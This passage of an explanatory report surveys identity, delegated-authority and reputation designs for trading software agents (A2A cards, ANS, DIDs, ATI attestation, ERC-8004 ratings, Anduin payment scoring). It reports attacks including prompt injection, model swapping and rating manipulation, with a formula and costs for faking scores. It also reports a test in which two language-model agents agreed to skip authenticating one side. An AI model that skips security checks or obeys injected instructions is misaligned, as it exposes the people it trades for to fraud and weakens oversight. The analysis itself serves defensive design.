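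These cases probably make sharing look easier than it is. Companies announce the exchanges they join but not the talks that fail, and participants supplied most of the favorable figures. For example, the announcement at the end of the DFRS pilot mentions tens of millions of messages, but it took an outside study to report that, well into the pilot, only one carmaker was connected to the DFRS server.

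## Systems in use: identity and reputation registries for software agents

Carmakers that share hazard warnings have signed the same agreement, and delivery companies that share flight plans have the same regulator. A buyer's agent looking for a new supplier online may share neither with the supplier. It has to find the supplier's agent and learn what it offers, then check whose agent it is, what it is authorized to agree to and how it has behaved before. Engineers have largely settled how agents find and talk to each other, but there are several competing designs for these checks.

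### Finding an agent and reading its card

Agent2Agent (A2A) is the main protocol for messages between agents. Google introduced it in 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Dubach (2026) counts more than 150 partner organizations by July 2025 in *MCP vs A2A in 2026*. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) similarly connects an agent to its tools.

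An A2A agent publishes an *agent card*, a short file that lists its skills and how to send it requests. The buyer's agent first has to know where to find this card. In May 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched DNS-AID, which lets firms publish their agents without a central registry by using the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names such as example.com.

The supplier writes its own card and can claim anything on it. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *InterSAGE* that A2A relies on ordinary web security and has no standard identity for the agents themselves. A secure connection to the supplier's website shows the buyer's agent that it has reached whoever controls that domain, but not who built the supplier's agent, what code it runs, or whether the firm can make the parts listed on the card.

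### What identity designs tie together

The Agent Name Service (ANS) bases an agent's identity on a domain name. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes how a firm registers an agent. A registration authority checks that the firm controls its domain, then arranges an ordinary certificate for the web server and a second certificate that names a particular version of the agent. The authority also enters the registration and any later changes in a *transparency log*, a record that it can add to but not edit.

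*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, listed by the IETF, describes three levels of checking that a buyer's agent could use to verify a supplier. At Bronze, the agent checks the supplier's certificates. Silver also compares them with details the supplier publishes in its DNS records, and Gold also checks the log. A fraudster who tricked an authority into issuing certificates for the supplier's domain would pass Bronze, but would fail Silver without control of the supplier's DNS records. To pass Gold, the fraudster would also need an entry in the log, where the real supplier could find it.

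A *decentralized identifier* (DID) doesn't need a domain. The agent creates its own key pair and can post the public key on a shared ledger. Signing with the private key proves only that the same party holds it each time, so other organizations add signed claims about the holder, called *verifiable credentials*. For example, an auditor could certify that a supplier meets a quality standard. A buyer's agent could then check the auditor's signature without contacting the auditor.

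Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, built a prototype of this on top of A2A and let language models run the procedure. Across more than 800 test runs, models forgot data they had already received, waited for messages that never came, and misspelled credential fields, which invalidated the signatures. In one run, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and both agents agreed that checking only one side was enough.

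The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, so newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a security check that two agents can agree to skip is a bad design with any model. The researchers plan to move the procedure into ordinary code and leave the model to decide what to disclose and how to interpret unusual claims.

Neither a domain nor a credential shows whether someone has swapped the model behind an agent or rewritten its instructions. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) uses attestation to detect these changes. An agent's organization signs a record of the approved model and tools, along with a hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions). Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is currently running, which the receiving organization compares with the approved record.

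Nguyen and Husain ran 14 kinds of attack against agents built on five small or older models. With no defenses, 43 percent of attempts failed, often because the model refused. With all defenses on, 84 percent failed. Attestation blocked every attempt to swap the model, all of which succeeded without it. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads, succeeded about half the time either way.

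The experiment did not test the comparison between organizations, which is the most original part of the design. All the simulated organizations ran inside one program, which compared each agent's setup directly with the approved version, without signed reports. In a real deployment, the report would come from the computer that runs the agent, so whoever controlled that computer could falsify it. The agent's own organization also decides which setup is approved, so if it instructs its agent to exaggerate, the hash of those instructions will still match the approved one.

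InterSAGE, the design by Zou and colleagues, would combine several of these ties. Its identity card has separate signatures for the developer, the code, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs, so someone who took over the operator's servers could not pass off altered code as the developer's. Tool providers would also sign the agent's claims to have their tools, which would make them much harder to fake.

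### What an agent may agree to

An agent that really does represent a supplier may still lack the authority to offer a 30 percent discount. Zou and colleagues propose credentials whose permissions cannot grow as one party passes them to another. If a firm lets its purchasing agent spend up to £10,000, and that agent gives a shipping agent a limit of £2,000, the shipping agent can pass on a limit of at most £2,000. The other side can check the signed limits before it accepts an offer.

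The receiving side can also enforce its own limits. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, a rule allowed an agent from one organization to read another's records but not change them. With this rule, 71 percent of attempted unauthorized changes failed, up from 16 percent without it. The rule did not stop them all because it applied only when the agent used a particular command to write to the database.

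### What was in use by late 2026

Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, compared downloads and programming activity as of November 19, 2026. A2A and MCP had largely become dominant for communication and tools, but no design had become dominant for identity or delegated authority. The most downloaded identity tool was Web Bot Auth, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. It identifies the agent that sends a web request, but not the party the agent acts for or what that party has authorized. Edwards heads two digital identity companies and so has an interest in reporting that no identity design is dominant, but Web Bot Auth is outside the family of DIDs and credentials that those companies work with.

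| Design | What it ties together | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | A web address and the agent's own description | In use |
| Web Bot Auth | A web request and the agent that sent it | In use |
| Agent Name Service | A domain, certificates and a log | Draft, with software to try |
| DIDs with credentials | A key and claims by third parties | Competing designs, prototypes |
| ATI | An organization, a model, tools and a prompt | Simulated, software released |
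| InterSAGE | A developer, code, an operator and a setting | Design on paper |
| ERC-8004 | A transferable token, a description and public ratings | In use on several blockchains |

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced its plans for ANS in June, and ANS has since become a Linux Foundation project. The ANS site, *Verifiable identity for AI agents* (Agent Name Service), still describes the specifications as drafts. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so a listing there does not make a document a standard.

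### An open registry with 173,473 agents

ERC-8004 is the only design in the table with public ratings of agents. According to Fintech Brainfood's *The agentic payments map*, it came from MetaMask, Google, Coinbase and the Ethereum Foundation. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain on January 29, 2026. It has three parts. An identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that links to a description, a reputation registry stores ratings, and a validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work.

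Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, anyone can register an agent, and anyone except an agent's owner or authorized operator can rate it. The owner can transfer the token that represents the agent to somebody else. Ratings are attached to the agent's ID number, so they pass to the new owner.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

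| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a description | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid description that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no payment proof or task reference | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
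| Rated agents with no ratings left without the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost to push a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

About 12,000 of the agents, or 7 percent, had a valid description that listed a service. The paper's abstract calls these services "live", but the researchers counted any service listed in an agent's file, whether or not it worked. They may also have missed some working agents, because they treated files with the wrong type label as invalid.

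Many entries came from bulk registration. The same description, of a trading agent "with on-chain reputation", appeared on 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, the top 1 percent of wallets owned 58.5 percent of the agents. Some of this concentration is innocent, because platforms register agents for their customers. One account on Base, for example, received 6,975 tokens and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses.

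The ratings had no common scale. Some ran from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, while some reviewers entered revenue in dollars. The registry can average whatever it holds and accepts values up to 10³⁸, so one rating can outweigh all the others. To move an average of m over n ratings to a target τ, an attacker submits a single rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9. One further rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

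A buyer's agent could ignore values outside the range 0 to 100, but fake ratings within that range can still raise an average. If an agent has eight ratings that average 80, eight fake ratings of 100 raise the average to 90. Most real agents had so few ratings that the median one needed only one fake to pass 90, which is why the costs in the table are so low. Among agents on Base with payments the researchers could trace to them, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a fake. The study does not show that anyone lost money by relying on these scores.

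The standard's designers left scoring to other services and did not intend the plain average to be a finished score. The registry's summary function requires the caller to list the reviewers whose ratings should count. Theory supports this choice, because a score can resist Sybils only if it treats some parties as special. But a buyer's agent new to the market doesn't know any reviewers, and Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to rate the reviewers did not yet exist.

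They also found no validation registry operating on the three blockchains. The measurements end in May and do not cover any later registries or changes to the standard.

### How sure the Sybil figures are

A new wallet needs currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to send it money first. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same source, including across blockchains.

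The researchers had no list of known fakes to test this rule against. The rule could easily flag genuine reviewers, because many people buy their first cryptocurrency on an exchange, which may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet. Those customers would all share a first funder. The researchers excluded smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders, but the paper describes no step to exclude exchange wallets. The rule could also miss an attacker who funded each wallet from a different source.

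The reviewers' behavior is more convincing evidence of coordination than their funding. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the total. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. The main rule would not have linked these wallets because their money came through a contract.

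Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found similar concentration without tracing money. One address wrote 645 of the 980 ratings given to the first 10,000 agents.

Coordinated ratings can be honest, since a monitoring service might test thousands of agents from several wallets. On Ethereum, however, the pattern looks like bought praise. Flagged ratings affected 81 percent of the rated agents with a valid description and a service, but only 9 percent of those with no link to a description. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 11 points. On BNB Smart Chain, removing them raised scores by about 9 points, so the flagged ratings there don't look like bought praise.

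On Base, the rule flagged 92.6 percent of the ratings that came with a reference to a payment, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such references are no sign of honesty, since the registry doesn't check them. But 669 of the 770 references included a code that leads to a real payment. Attackers may have paid themselves, reviewers may have cited other people's payments, or the rule may have flagged genuine customers. The figures are good evidence that a few sources wrote most of the ratings, but weaker evidence of how many reviewers were frauds.

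### Rating suppliers by who pays them

Payments are harder to fake than ratings if the money has to go to somebody else. Ramji and colleagues built Anduin on this idea, using 66 million payments that agents and other software made through x402, a protocol for paying over the web. The payments were made on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026 and totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. The researchers did the work at Circle, which has an interest in making payment records useful because it issues USDC, the digital dollar in which most of these payments settle.

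Anduin rates a new supplier by the payments that link it to a buyer. It looks for other customers of the suppliers the buyer already uses, then at where else those customers spend money. Suppose the buyer has paid supplier P $4. Customer 1 has paid $8 to P and $8 to a new supplier, Q. Customer 2 has paid $1 to each. Anduin's three algorithms give Q different scores:

- The first calculates the maximum flow from the buyer to Q. All of it has to pass through the buyer's own $4, so Q scores 4.
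- The second lets each customer use the buyer's $4 separately. Customer 1 contributes 4 and customer 2 contributes 1, so Q scores 5.
- The third also counts the $4 once for each customer, but pools the resulting $8. Customer 1 can use all of it, so Q scores 8.

If all of Q's customers are fake, all three algorithms cap its score at what those customers pay to the buyer's existing suppliers, assuming the attacker controls none of those suppliers.

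To test the ratings, Ramji and colleagues used payments up to June 21 to predict which new supplier each buyer would pay next. They could check the predictions for 813 buyers, whose lists of candidate suppliers averaged 381 entries. They also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to put a fake supplier at the top of all 813 lists.

| Method | Put the actual choice first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
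|---|---|---|---|
| Count all customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Count customers who share a supplier with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, separate flows | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, pooled flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The pooled version predicted no better than counting customers who share a supplier, but faking first place cost 23 times as much. Maximum flow predicted poorly because it gave several suppliers the same top score for 78 percent of buyers. The paper's headline accuracy of 23.6 percent and its attack cost of $8,259 come from different ways of weighting payments. With the weighting used for the attack cost, accuracy was 22.8 percent.

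The $8,259 comes to about $10 per buyer, or 20 percent of what the 813 buyers had spent. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of its list for $291, about 2 percent of that. The true cost could be lower, because the fake customers receive real services for their money, and an attacker that needed those services anyway would lose very little.

Anduin also measures which suppliers buyers choose, not how good the service is. A popular supplier that cheats its customers would score well until they stopped paying it. The researchers got their best predictions by counting the days on which a customer paid a supplier, which ranked the chosen supplier first 25.5 percent of the time. That makes sense, since customers who come back are more likely to be satisfied.

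The 813 buyers were also less than 1 percent of the 136,646 in the data, because few came back within 30 days and even fewer tried an established supplier they had not used before. A buyer with no past payments gets no ratings.

### Who should vouch for a stranger?

Supporters of open registries can argue that no platform or competitor should decide who gets to trade. A small firm can register an agent for a transaction fee, and anyone can inspect the records. Xiong and colleagues could measure suspicious ratings only because the ratings and the funding behind them were public. Outsiders can rarely make such measurements in a private marketplace.

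To improve the registries, Xiong and colleagues recommend checking that each rating follows a real payment, grouping reviewers by funder, and limiting how much each reviewer's ratings count (one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times). They also suggest using the median rating instead of the average. That change alone would do little, because flagged reviewers wrote more than 90 percent of the ratings on two of the three blockchains.

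Domain names already work across the internet, and established firms have names that their customers recognize. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, argues that building on domain names would keep agents from splitting into closed systems run by a few companies. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to ANS, but the argument is a good one for well-known firms. An agent at an airline's own domain almost certainly belongs to the airline. An unfamiliar domain is much weaker evidence, because anyone can buy one for a few dollars.

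Sine also describes a supplier that buys a purchasing agent, keeps its software and domain, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. ANS could reveal the change if the new owner registered it. If the owner quietly edited the agent's instructions, the domain and certificates would look the same.

Accredited issuers can check facts that neither a domain nor a payment history shows, such as whether a firm has a license and who is legally responsible for its agent. Regulated finance requires such checks. Gong (2026) explains in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a software agent cannot act as a counterparty there until firms have opened accounts, screened for money laundering and settled who is liable.

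The difficulty is deciding who may issue credentials. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues do not settle this but suggest adapting the EU's eIDAS rules, under which authorities supervise trusted issuers and publish lists of them. Ramji and colleagues object that human reviewers cannot keep up with the number of services, and that a curated list makes everyone depend on one authority's judgment. A list run by established suppliers could also keep new competitors out.

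None of these forms of identity shows how an agent will behave. According to the ANS site, ANS "establishes identity" and leaves applications to decide what a peer may do. A supplier's agent could have a famous domain, a valid credential and unaltered instructions, and still give a false carbon footprint figure. Identity tells the buyer whom to sue and lets other buyers link the complaint to the supplier, but the figure still needs checking.

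Larger deals justify more checking. Ramji and colleagues mention evaluators that hold a payment until they have checked the work and charge a minimum of around $1. That is too much for a one-cent data request, where a buyer can afford to try a few bad suppliers. For a £100,000 parts contract, an accredited audit is comparatively cheap, and a payment-based rating that an attacker can capture for $291 offers very little protection.
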